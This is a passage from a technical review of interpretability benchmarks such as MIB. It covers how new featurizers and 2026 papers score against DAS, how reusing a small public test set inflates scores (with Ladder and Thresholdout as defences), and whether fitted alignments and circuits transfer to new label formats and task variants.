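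The matrices $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned. GeLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The orthogonal featurizer omits the small network and applies only tanh.

Arad and colleagues write that the small network is active only during training. If so, the finished alignment would be an ordinary rotation learned by gradient descent in an unusual way. They still call for more controls, because a flexible featurizer might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the language model.

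The largest gains were on *RAVEL*. For a city's country, the score at the best layer rose from 64% with DAS to 79% with the orthogonal featurizer, and the average over layers rose from 58% to 70%. The best-layer score rose from 70% to 79% for language and from 83% to 89% for continent. *RAVEL* may have no private test set, in which case the team could have scored many versions on the same 1,000 pairs. Picking the best of even a thousand equally good versions would add only about five points by luck, so the 15-point gain for country is almost certainly real.

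It is less clear that the tanh caused the improvement, because Arad and colleagues compare the entries with published DAS scores and don't report a version of DAS trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The gains elsewhere were small. The score for the answer position in Llama-3.1 rose from 91% to 94%, which is well within the sampling error for so few questions. The score for the carry stayed at 65%, and its average over layers fell from 54% to 53%. The two featurizers also did about equally well wherever both have a score, so the extra network seems to have added little. There were no entries for Gemma-2, ARC or IOI.

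### How do papers from 2026 report MIB scores?

Three papers from 2026 use the benchmark in different ways. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces MFA, which describes activations by regions and their local geometry instead of by a single set of directions. The paper trains MFA on MIB's training split and reports results on the validation split, for the answer position and for *RAVEL*. MFA consistently beat the unsupervised baselines and was often competitive with the supervised ones. But if the researchers also used the validation split to choose settings, the scores are probably somewhat too high, especially on the small MCQA set.

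*PLOT* (2026), which locates variables using optimal transport, uses its own data. It calibrates two settings for each variable and then tests on separate held-out pairs. In half of its test sets the counterfactual input changes the variable, and in the other half it doesn't. Reporting both prevents a method from scoring well by doing nothing. *PLOT* criticises MIB and earlier work for mixing the two kinds of pair, and the addition and *RAVEL* scores show that this criticism is fair. However, scores from *PLOT*'s test sets can't be compared with those on MIB's leaderboard.

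*Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports the most complete set of MIB scores. It doesn't say which test set it used, but its question counts indicate that it was almost certainly the public one. For the color questions, after discarding those that Gemma-2 gets wrong, it tests the network on 50 pairs in which the answer moves, 35 in which the letters change, and 37 in which both happen. Mueller and colleagues report that Gemma-2 answers 100%, 70% and 74% of these three versions correctly on the public test set. Out of 50 questions, those percentages give exactly 50, 35 and 37, and another set of 50 questions would be unlikely to produce the same three numbers.

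The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* needs no labeled pairs. The researcher specifies the answers that a variable can produce and a rule for how they should change, and the method gets the expected answers from the network. At the best layer, it matches or beats the published DAS scores on 10 of the 12 comparisons in MCQA, ARC and addition. For example, it reaches 92% for the answer position on ARC in Llama-3.1, compared with 84% for DAS.

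Much of this advantage came from more training, since the published DAS baselines had used fewer examples and updates. When the researchers retrained DAS at one layer of Gemma-2 with the same number of examples and updates as their own method, it scored 91.7% on the answer position, and their method scored 90.2%. A new method may therefore beat the published DAS score only because it was trained for longer. A private test set can't reveal this, because longer training can produce a better alignment.

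The published baselines have also changed between versions of the MIB paper. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes a discrepancy in the addition scores and uses the ones it could reproduce with the released code. The June 2025 version also differs from those later figures elsewhere. It gives 61% instead of 64% for DAS on country in Llama-3.1. For the mask over principal components on the answer letter, the best layer scores 60% in the June version and 99% in the later figures, a bigger change than any gain in the competition. On IOI, the researchers could not reproduce the published DAS error of 2.08 for the subject's name and got 2.93 instead.

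*Whose Effect Is It?* found a similar problem in another benchmark, *CausalGym*. Its released code mixes up the token positions of the base and counterfactual inputs, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 entries, so the main result held.

MIB's leaderboard is meant to settle such disagreements, because the organisers run every submission on the same private data. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that the leaderboard had no entry for addition in November 2026. The competition report, however, includes a score for an addition entry. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reached 64% for the carry in Llama-3.1, one percentage point below the DAS baseline.

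## How can repeated use of a public test set fit explanations to it, and has it happened?

Much of the 2026 work on MIB reports scores on data that anyone can download, so a developer can check the score after every change to a method. With each check, random variation in the score may influence what the developer does next. In theory, this can quickly make scores on the test set unreliable. Studies of ordinary machine learning have found much milder effects, but mostly on test sets far larger than those in interpretability.

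### How a score picks up luck

Suppose a developer is looking for where a model represents the position of the right answer in MIB's color questions, and scores each attempt on the 50 public test questions. DAS gets 84% at layer 14, and switching to layer 17 raises the score to 88%. Doubling the number of directions gives 90%, a lower learning rate gives 92%, and a different loss gives 94%.

Some of the changes probably improved the alignment, but each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so others may have raised the score by chance. The developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, so the final 94% is probably too high.

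A researcher who works outside a fixed benchmark can also revise the causal model. This changes which outputs count as hits, because the causal model supplies the correct answers. Image classification has no equivalent, because a photograph's correct label doesn't depend on the method. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the DAS alignment for the carry has found the tens digit of the answer instead. Someone could reasonably adopt the tens digit as the new variable, but that hypothesis came from the old pairs, so they can't also serve as an independent test of it.

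### When the alternatives are fixed in advance

The mildest case is a developer who writes down $k$ alignments before seeing any test scores. For one alignment and $n$ independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score differs from the true IIA by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of the $k$ alignments is at most $k$ times as large. Setting $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving gives

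$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ scores are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values. For $\delta=0.05$, the bound in percentage points is:

| Alternatives | 50 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 8.0 | 2.5 |

The number of alternatives matters surprisingly little, because it enters through a logarithm. The size of the test set matters much more.

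These are guarantees, and the typical error is smaller. If 100 alignments all have a true IIA of 90% and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 92% on 1,000 pairs and about 99% on 50 pairs.

### When each choice depends on the last score

The bound fails once scores influence later submissions, because the developer no longer chooses the alignments independently of the test pairs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to calculate how much larger the error can then be. A score on $n$ pairs can take $n+1$ values. If the developer reacts to each value differently, up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different alignments could be the $k$-th submission, and the bound has to cover all of them. The logarithm of that number is about $k\ln n$, so the error can grow roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. For 100 submissions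 and 1,000 pairs, the bound on the error rises from 6 points to about 59.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, show that errors of this order really can occur. Their attack works on a leaderboard that hides a list of yes/no answers and returns the accuracy of each submission:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that get at least half of the answers right.
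3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists that were kept, and submit the result.

On 1,000 questions, a list of random guesses scores 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The lists that survive the second step average about 51.3%. Because the survivors have this edge independently of each other, the vote adds it up. As long as $k$ is well below $n$, the final list scores about $50+23\sqrt{k/n}$ percent. With 100 random lists that is 57%, and with 1,000 it is about 71%. Picking the best of 1,000 random lists would give only about 55%. On new questions the final list would score 50%, because it was built from random guesses. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 leaderboard answers and 8,000 others, and found that the leaderboard score became strongly inflated while accuracy on the other answers stayed near chance.

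An honest analyst can do something similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a common way to build a classifier. Their data had 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout sets, and combined the 500 strongest. With 10,000 examples in each set, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. A researcher follows much the same procedure when they pick features one at a time because each helps on both the training pairs and the public test pairs, and then swap all of them together.

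The voting attack matters more for private test sets, because a developer who wanted to cheat on a public one could just train on it. MIB lets developers upload a script that chooses the token position for each prompt, and such a script could also choose which of two alignments to use. Suppose the two alignments disagree on 10 of the 50 private color questions and each is right on five. The developer submits 100 scripts that choose between them by arbitrary fixed rules, then submits a majority vote of the higher-scoring ones. The vote would get about nine of the ten right and raise the score by about 9 points, without the developer seeing a question. At two submissions a week this would take a year, and anyone who read the scripts would notice.

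### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a defence called Thresholdout, which reveals a holdout score only when it disagrees with a score the developer already has. An interpretability leaderboard could run it as follows:

1. The organisers choose a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times they will reveal a discrepancy.
2. For each submission, they compute IIA on a set of pairs that the developer has and on the holdout pairs.
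3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, give or take some random noise, they return the score on the developer's own pairs.
4. If the scores differ by more, they return the holdout score with random noise added and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, they stop answering.

A developer who isn't overfitting learns only that the two scores roughly agree, which reveals very little about the holdout pairs. The noise limits any single pair's influence on the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of submissions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of detected discrepancies grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When they made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

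The guarantee requires far more data than interpretability benchmarks have. For 100 submissions, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the theorem require about 1.4 million holdout pairs. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation used much looser settings with 10,000 examples. Even loose settings would work poorly for the color questions. If the true IIA is 90%, the difference between scores on two sets of 50 questions has a standard error of 6 points. Avoiding frequent false alarms would require a threshold of around 12 points, which is often larger than the differences between good methods.

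The two sets of pairs must also come from the same distribution. MIB's private sentences for indirect object identification have new names and templates, so an alignment could score lower on them because it depends on familiar names. Thresholdout would count this as a discrepancy and use some of its budget on it, even though repeated use of the test did not cause the drop.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, gives up on reporting an accurate score for every submission and tracks only the best one:

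1. The organisers keep a record of the best score announced so far.
2. They score each new submission on the hidden pairs.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than a fixed step, they round it to a multiple of that step, announce it and update the record.
4. Otherwise they repeat the old record.

With a step of 5 points, the record can rise at most about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The developer therefore learns nothing from most submissions except that they failed to beat the record. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the announced record is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so the number of submissions, $k$, again appears only inside a logarithm. As with Thresholdout, the guarantee is weak for small test sets. For 1,000 pairs and 100 submissions, the proof bounds the error at about 33 points, even with the best choice of step.

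In practice the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Under the voting attack, its announced scores had only a small bias. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, and got nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's leaderboard.

They used a version with no fixed step, which compares the new submission with the previous best on each item and announces an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error. On 50 color questions, an alignment that gains four questions and loses one would get a new score, but one that gains two and loses one would not. This threshold is low, roughly a 15% significance level, but it would hide many of the one-question differences that a developer might otherwise try to build on.

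The main drawback for interpretability would be that methods that don't set a record get no score. Researchers want to know that sparse autoencoder features do no better than neurons, for instance, and they could not learn this from a strict Ladder once DAS had set a higher record. The organisers could keep a separate record for each team or type of method, but that reveals more about the hidden pairs. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) quantifies this for a participant with several accounts, showing that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

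MIB also reports scores for many combinations of task and network, and a method that is poor overall can still be the best on one of them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards whose users can weight several criteria however they like. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the necessary test-set size grows only as $\log k$. But it also grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the order of $\sqrt{k}$ that unrestricted adaptive questions require, and a number of criteria proportional to $\log k$ is enough to reach that limit.

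Allouah and Duchi tested this on archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Their attack used random routers, which are rules for choosing which of two models answers each prompt, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. When the leaderboard released only new records on the average score, the final router falsely came first in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard released the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. The attacks used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, far more than MIB's weekly limit allows. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

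The danger is smaller if users compare methods on one column at a time, because the number of possible records then grows only linearly with the number of columns. A leaderboard with 12 columns and a step of 5 points could show at most about 240 improvements. Running a separate Ladder for each column would therefore be safer for MIB than letting users rank methods by any weighted average.

### Why old benchmarks held up so well

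In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether these worst cases were typical by rebuilding the test sets of two standard image benchmarks after almost a decade of heavy use. They followed the original procedures to collect 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested a wide range of published classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

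Such a drop can have several causes. If $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are its error rates on the full distributions behind them, then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}})+(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})+(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is any difference in difficulty between the distributions, and the third is sampling error on the new set. Sampling error was about a point, much too small to explain the drops.

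To tell whether adaptive overfitting or harder images explained the drop in accuracy, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new one, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The drop apparently came from harder images. When Recht and colleagues included only the easiest of the images they had collected, they could almost exactly recover the original ImageNet accuracies.

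Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison because Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) analysed 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which used plain accuracy. In most of those 34, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Some of the best submissions did slightly worse on the private part, but typically by less than a point, even in contests with tens of thousands of submissions.

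Part of the explanation is the size of the test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating this kind of overfitting, says that machine-learning test sets usually have at least ten thousand items and that a single round of testing at that size is little cause for concern. Mania and colleagues calculate that the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set are enough to score about 257,000 models, all to within one point, if the models are fixed in advance.

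Models also make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, a pair of them was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Testing a hundred near-copies of a model therefore gives far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score. Taking the similarity into account let Mania and colleagues guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models. Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are already behaving as if a Ladder were in place.

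### How much does tuning on the test set add?

These studies observed what researchers happened to do, whereas Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran an experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. For each of five datasets, they trained eight types of model with 30 random settings each, and repeated this 30 times with new data splits, training 36,000 models in total. In each repetition, they chose the best setting once by validation score and once by test score, then compared the test scores of the two choices.

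On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score added only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On RTE, a small language task with 2,767 examples across training, validation and testing, it added 1.3 to 2.8 points. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the rankings hardly changed, because all the scores rose by similar amounts. This weakens one part of the reassuring evidence from ImageNet. A preserved ranking shows that no model gained an unusual advantage from the test set, but it can't rule out that all of them gained a little. When only one model at a time was tuned on the test set and its competitors were tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor.

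Interpretability comparisons can easily be uneven in this way. A research group may spend weeks improving its own method and then copy the published score for DAS. If the group used the public test set to guide its choices, its method has an advantage over the baseline. Random search is a weak form of adaptive reuse, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because the 30 settings don't depend on each other's scores. A person who changes the method after studying its failures could overfit more.

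### Where reuse has caused more trouble

The exceptions in the Kaggle data were five competitions with unusually large gaps between public and private accuracy. One had a public set of 90 examples, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they all came from seven people. The fifth had a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of these as clear cases of adaptive overfitting, since small sets also produce large gaps by chance. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. None of MIB's current test sets comes close to that. Its private sentences for indirect object identification also probably share about 11 templates, which is the same problem as taking all the examples from seven people.

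*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), which describes a contest entry, compares how each design decision affected scores on the public and private data. The public leaderboard used 103 frames and reported scores to five decimals. Decisions that improved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private data too, while smaller gains did not carry over. This is only one entry in one contest, but the result matches what the theory predicts for a developer who trusts small improvements on a small test set.

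A competition for AI agents produced a larger reversal, but it is weaker evidence. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that one team scored 45.45% on the public tasks and 63.64% on the private ones, which would have put it ahead of several teams that had beaten it by 18 points in public. The paper attributes this to strategies that favored robustness over the public score. But all of these scores are multiples of one eleventh, so each set may have had only 11 scored items. An 18-point difference would then be just two items, which could easily be luck.

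Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent reuse if participants keep receiving scores on it. The ARC Prize, a competition on abstract visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions in MIB, used the same 100 hidden puzzles for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them, and calls this a significant risk of overfitting. For the next version, the organisers made two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one for leaderboard scores during the competition and one for the final ranking (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). To do the same, MIB's organisers would have to write new questions, because MIB has a single private set and its 50 color questions are too few to split.

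It is hard to say how much overfitting occurred on these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 66 papers, finds drops of 10–20% from public to private scores, but only 13 of the papers report both. The drops could also come from differences in difficulty between the sets.

### Language-model leaderboards and exposure

Developers can also choose which scores the public gets to see. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that a few companies could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to the release of Llama 4. Fresh prompts arrive every day, so nobody can memorise a fixed test set, but the highest of 27 noisy scores still tends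 to be too high. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

An interpretability leaderboard would have the same problem if teams could withdraw bad scores, or if they submitted many variants and reported only the best. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently, which conflicts with the Ladder because it protects the test set by withholding most scores. MIB's organisers could get some of the benefits of both approaches by showing developers only their best scores so far during the year, then publishing every score when they retire the private set.

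Singh and colleagues also found that the largest companies received a much larger share of the prompts and votes than others, and tested how much training on such data helps. Raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could be a real improvement on the prompts that Arena users write. The result shows how much a developer can gain from knowing the distribution, even without seeing the test items.

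*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolates the effect of training on particular test answers. It created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values to insert and nothing in the question to show which was correct. It put half of the answers in the training data of one copy of a model and the other half in that of a second copy, so that each task could be scored with a copy trained on its answer and a copy that wasn't. Across two models and two kinds of programming task, training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was almost the same when the questions were paraphrased, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names in the code or database were also changed.

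This is training on test answers, which is a more direct form of contamination than adaptive reuse. In an interpretability benchmark, the equivalent would be to fit DAS on the public test pairs. The result suggests that organisers can't clean up a leaked set of pairs by rewording them. (The network may separately have seen MIB's science questions during its own training. That could raise its accuracy, but it wouldn't tell DAS where the network stores the answer.)

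### Has it happened in interpretability?

Researchers in this field do reuse test data. The original *RAVEL* experiments reported the best of 32 layers on the test split, and MIB's best-layer scores involve a similar choice. The papers on *RAVEL*, MIB and the BlackboxNLP competition don't measure how much this has inflated published scores. The close match between MIB's public and private circuit scores doesn't show this either, because nobody had tuned those methods on the public set.

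If reusing a test set has caused a problem, it is most likely in indirect object identification, which researchers have studied heavily, often in the same small network, GPT-2 Small. Earlier findings about the task also supplied the causal model that MIB now tests, and methods that did well on the task were more likely to attract further work. We can't tell from MIB's new names and templates whether a method works better on this kind of sentence than on others, which is the hill-climbing that Mueller and colleagues warn about.

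Overfitting is likely to be worse here than on ImageNet. There are only 50 color questions, a thousandth of the number of ImageNet validation images. A developer who tries 32 layers, three token positions, four numbers of directions, three learning rates and three random starts has 3,456 alignments to choose from. If all of them had a true IIA of 90% and independent errors, about 18 would get all 50 questions right. Trying thousands of variants is realistic, because fitting a rotation to a few hundred pairs takes much less compute than training an image classifier.

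This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes the alignments are independent. Neighboring layers tend to share their errors, so picking the best of 3,456 alignments may inflate the score no more than picking the best of a few dozen independent ones would. Shared errors are also why ImageNet's test set stayed reliable despite repeated use. MIB is also young, and the BlackboxNLP competition attracted only a handful of teams, while some Kaggle contests received tens of thousands of submissions. Some of the main findings, such as the 15-point gain over DAS for a city's country, involve gaps too large for selection to explain.

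On balance, the size of the test set matters more than the field. Ordinary tuning probably inflates scores on 1,000 pairs by a point or two at most, provided the pairs don't come from just a few templates or entities. On the 50 color questions, inflation of several points is quite plausible, so a lead of two or three questions after extensive tuning on the public set is very weak evidence that the leading explanation is better.

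Interpretability researchers could check for this overfitting more easily than Recht and colleagues could for images, because a program can generate most of the pairs. They could create 10,000 new addition or indirect-object pairs from the public templates, rerun published alignments and circuits on them, and check whether scores drop more for those published later. They could also repeat the experiment of Fregonara and colleagues with DAS, choosing its settings once by validation score and once by public test score, and compare both versions on the new pairs. This second experiment would be especially useful for the color questions, where the choice of 50 items probably matters most.

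## Do alignments carry over to kinds of counterfactual they were not fitted on?

Ten thousand new pairs generated from MIB's public templates could reveal overfitting to the old pairs, but they would contain the same kinds of counterfactual, as do most private test sets. For example, all of MIB's color questions label their options with capital letters. To find out whether an alignment depends on such a detail, researchers have to test the already fitted alignment on pairs that change something that should make no difference according to the causal model, such as the labels, the wording or the form of the answer.

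### Price brackets in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* included several tests of this kind in 2023. It applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to answer yes if an item's price was between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. One causal model has a single variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. Another adds a variable for whether the price is below the upper limit. At their best sites, the alignments reached an IIA of 90% for the first model and 86% for the second, while random directions scored about 50%.

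The researchers then fitted the lower-limit variable again on only one price bracket, $5.49 to $8.49, and tested it without refitting on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 94% on the old bracket and 95% on the new one. This rules out the possibility that the fitted features record only whether the price is above $5.49. With one bracket in training, such features do just as well as features that record whether the price is above the current lower limit. On the new bracket, the two kinds of feature differ for every price between $2.51 and $5.49, which is about 30% of the range of possible prices.

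Two more tests used the model with both limits. Putting unrelated text before the instruction gave an IIA of 83%, and so did asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". Alpaca's own accuracy was 84% in both cases. With the new answer words, the alignment did worse in the top layers at the last token, where the network is probably already preparing a particular word. The 83% scores are the best over all layers and tokens, so the best site could have moved between tests. But the pattern of scores across sites stayed similar, correlating with the original at 0.99 for the added text and 0.87 for the new answer words.

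The alignment also partly worked on questions that Alpaca got wrong, which MIB would discard. IIA on 1,000 of these was 71%, so Alpaca may often have made the right comparisons and then made a mistake in a later step.

As a control, the researchers ran the same search on a randomly initialised network that could not do the task. The search found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about what a network would get by always giving the most common answer. On the transfer tests, IIA fell to 0%.

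### New labels for the same options

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, the researchers changed the option labels in MIB's color questions. They first used DAS and two versions of their own method to fit 16 directions in Gemma-2, at layer 17 and the last token, for the position of the right answer, using the original capital letters. They then froze the directions and relabeled the options in 150 test pairs with a–d, with 1–4, or with the digits in a different order for each question. The base and counterfactual inputs could have different labels. For example, if the right answer is third in a counterfactual input labeled 1–4, and the base input's labels are X, C, P and A, the causal model predicts P.

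The features from all three methods scored 100% when both inputs used lowercase letters. They scored 92.4–95.8% when the counterfactual input used digits and the base input used the original letters. When the base input used digits, they scored only 45.3–49.3%, although Gemma-2 answers 95.0% of digit-labeled questions correctly.

The perfect score is the weakest evidence of the three. When both questions use a–d, the letter at the predicted position is also the counterfactual input's own answer, so a swap that just copied the letter would pass too. Whole-state patching also scored 100%. In a separate test, the counterfactual input used lowercase letters and the base input used capitals. The learned features never made the network output the lowercase letter, which makes simple copying unlikely.

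The digit-labeled counterfactual inputs are more informative because they contain no option letters to copy, so the features must carry something close to the position. But a digit can also indicate the position, since the option labeled 3 is always third when the digits are in order. This seems to have helped whole-state patching, which fell from 86.0% to 48.7% when the digits were shuffled.

Even the low score with digits in the base input overstates how well the swap worked. A third of it is measured on pairs in which the answer stays in the same position, so making no swap would score about 32%. If the swap left the answers in those pairs unchanged, it moved the answer to the predicted position in only about 20–26% of the other pairs.

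The two kinds of relabeling test different steps of the causal model. Changing the counterfactual input's labels tests whether the features hold the position, while changing the base input's labels tests whether the later layers use those features to choose a label. When the labels were switched to digits, the alignment still passed the first test but mostly failed the second.

Better directions at the same site would probably not have helped, because even copying the entire vector from one digit-labeled question to another gave the predicted answer only 49.3% of the time. Much of the information that determines the answer must therefore be elsewhere, perhaps in the option tokens in later layers. Fitting a new alignment on digit-labeled questions could help locate it, but the researchers kept the original features. They also tested only one layer of one network.

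MIB's ordinary test would not have detected any of this. All three methods score between 88% and 92% on its lettered questions and would presumably score about the same on private questions with the same kind of labels.

### Vectors that carry the format too

Features can also contain the expected answer format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads that cause a network to perform a task shown in examples. They extracted vectors for finding antonyms from Llama-3.1 70B and added each one to an English prompt ending in "salty". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples mostly promoted pieces of French words, and the one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53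 points.

They then chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in different formats. The resulting vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively. These vectors generally worked more consistently across formats but had smaller effects when the formats matched. The top five heads by causal effect and the top five by consistency did not overlap in any of the four networks. These experiments add a vector instead of swapping features, so they don't measure IIA. But DAS also selects for causal effect, and its loss doesn't favor directions that work in a format missing from the training pairs.

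*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports transfer about 90% of the time between tasks with structurally similar output formats. Transfer was 0% when the operation was the same but the output format differed, such as between giving a length as "5" and giving it as "five".

### Circuits on variants of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a larger set of transfer tests on circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as indirect object identification with two or three people, active or passive sentences, and names or single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit with 5% of the network's connections. They then compared this circuit with another variant's circuit on the other variant's held-out prompts, and counted a failure only if the first circuit did worse by more than the sampling noise.

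Across three networks, 43 of the 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither, so 172 of 272 tests (63%) succeeded. Sequence completion always transferred. Some failures were large on entity binding, where the network has to recall which item belongs with which container. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

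One-way transfer is hard to interpret. The circuit that transfers may contain everything the other variant needs plus extra parts, or the two variants may use different mechanisms that overlap.

A circuit fitted to several variants together can score well on all of them even when circuits fitted to one variant don't carry over to another. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits fitted to each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit largely combined the connections of the other two. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both.

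### When the search matches the test

A circuit test also has to specify the values of everything outside the circuit. MIB takes these values from the counterfactual input, which is called counterfactual ablation. Mean ablation instead uses each component's average over many inputs. This choice also affects the search for a circuit, because EAP multiplies a gradient by the difference between a component's ordinary value and its replacement. For example, if a component responds to the sentence template, which the base and counterfactual inputs share, it might output 5 on both inputs but average 2 over the dataset. The difference is then 0 with counterfactual ablation, which gives EAP no basis for including the component, and 3 with mean ablation, which can lead EAP to include it.

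In their April 2025 preprint, Mueller and colleagues compared the two kinds of search by testing all the circuits with counterfactual ablation. The counterfactual search had the better CMD in 10 of 11 combinations of task and network and tied in the other. Its advantage was large on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but small on ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1 (0.18 against 0.20, where lower is better). They had expected the counterfactual search to do better, partly because it resembled the test and partly because counterfactual ablation isolates the difference between the two inputs more precisely.

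The second reason is a real advantage, because a component that responds only to the template is irrelevant to why the network prefers John to Nick. The first reason would help any method that uses the same ablation as the test, whether or not that method explains the network better.

The small transformer with a known circuit is a partial check, because its score doesn't involve ablation. Mean ablation did slightly better there than the counterfactual search, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only one small network, but it suggests that the counterfactual search's lead comes partly from being tested with the same kind of ablation it used. Scoring every circuit under both kinds of ablation would show how much of the lead comes from this match.

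DAS has a similar advantage in MIB's other track because it trains on the same kinds of counterfactual used for testing. Its lead over methods with less of this supervision may shrink on a kind that no method trained on.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If an alignment describes how a network gets answers right, it might also help predict when the network will get them wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called counterfactual simulation:

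1. Fit features for a causal variable on ordinary inputs, using DAS.
2. Copy those features from an unfamiliar input into several familiar ones that the network answers correctly.
3. Check how well the outputs match the causal model's predictions. The better the match, the more likely the network's own answer to the unfamiliar input is to be right.

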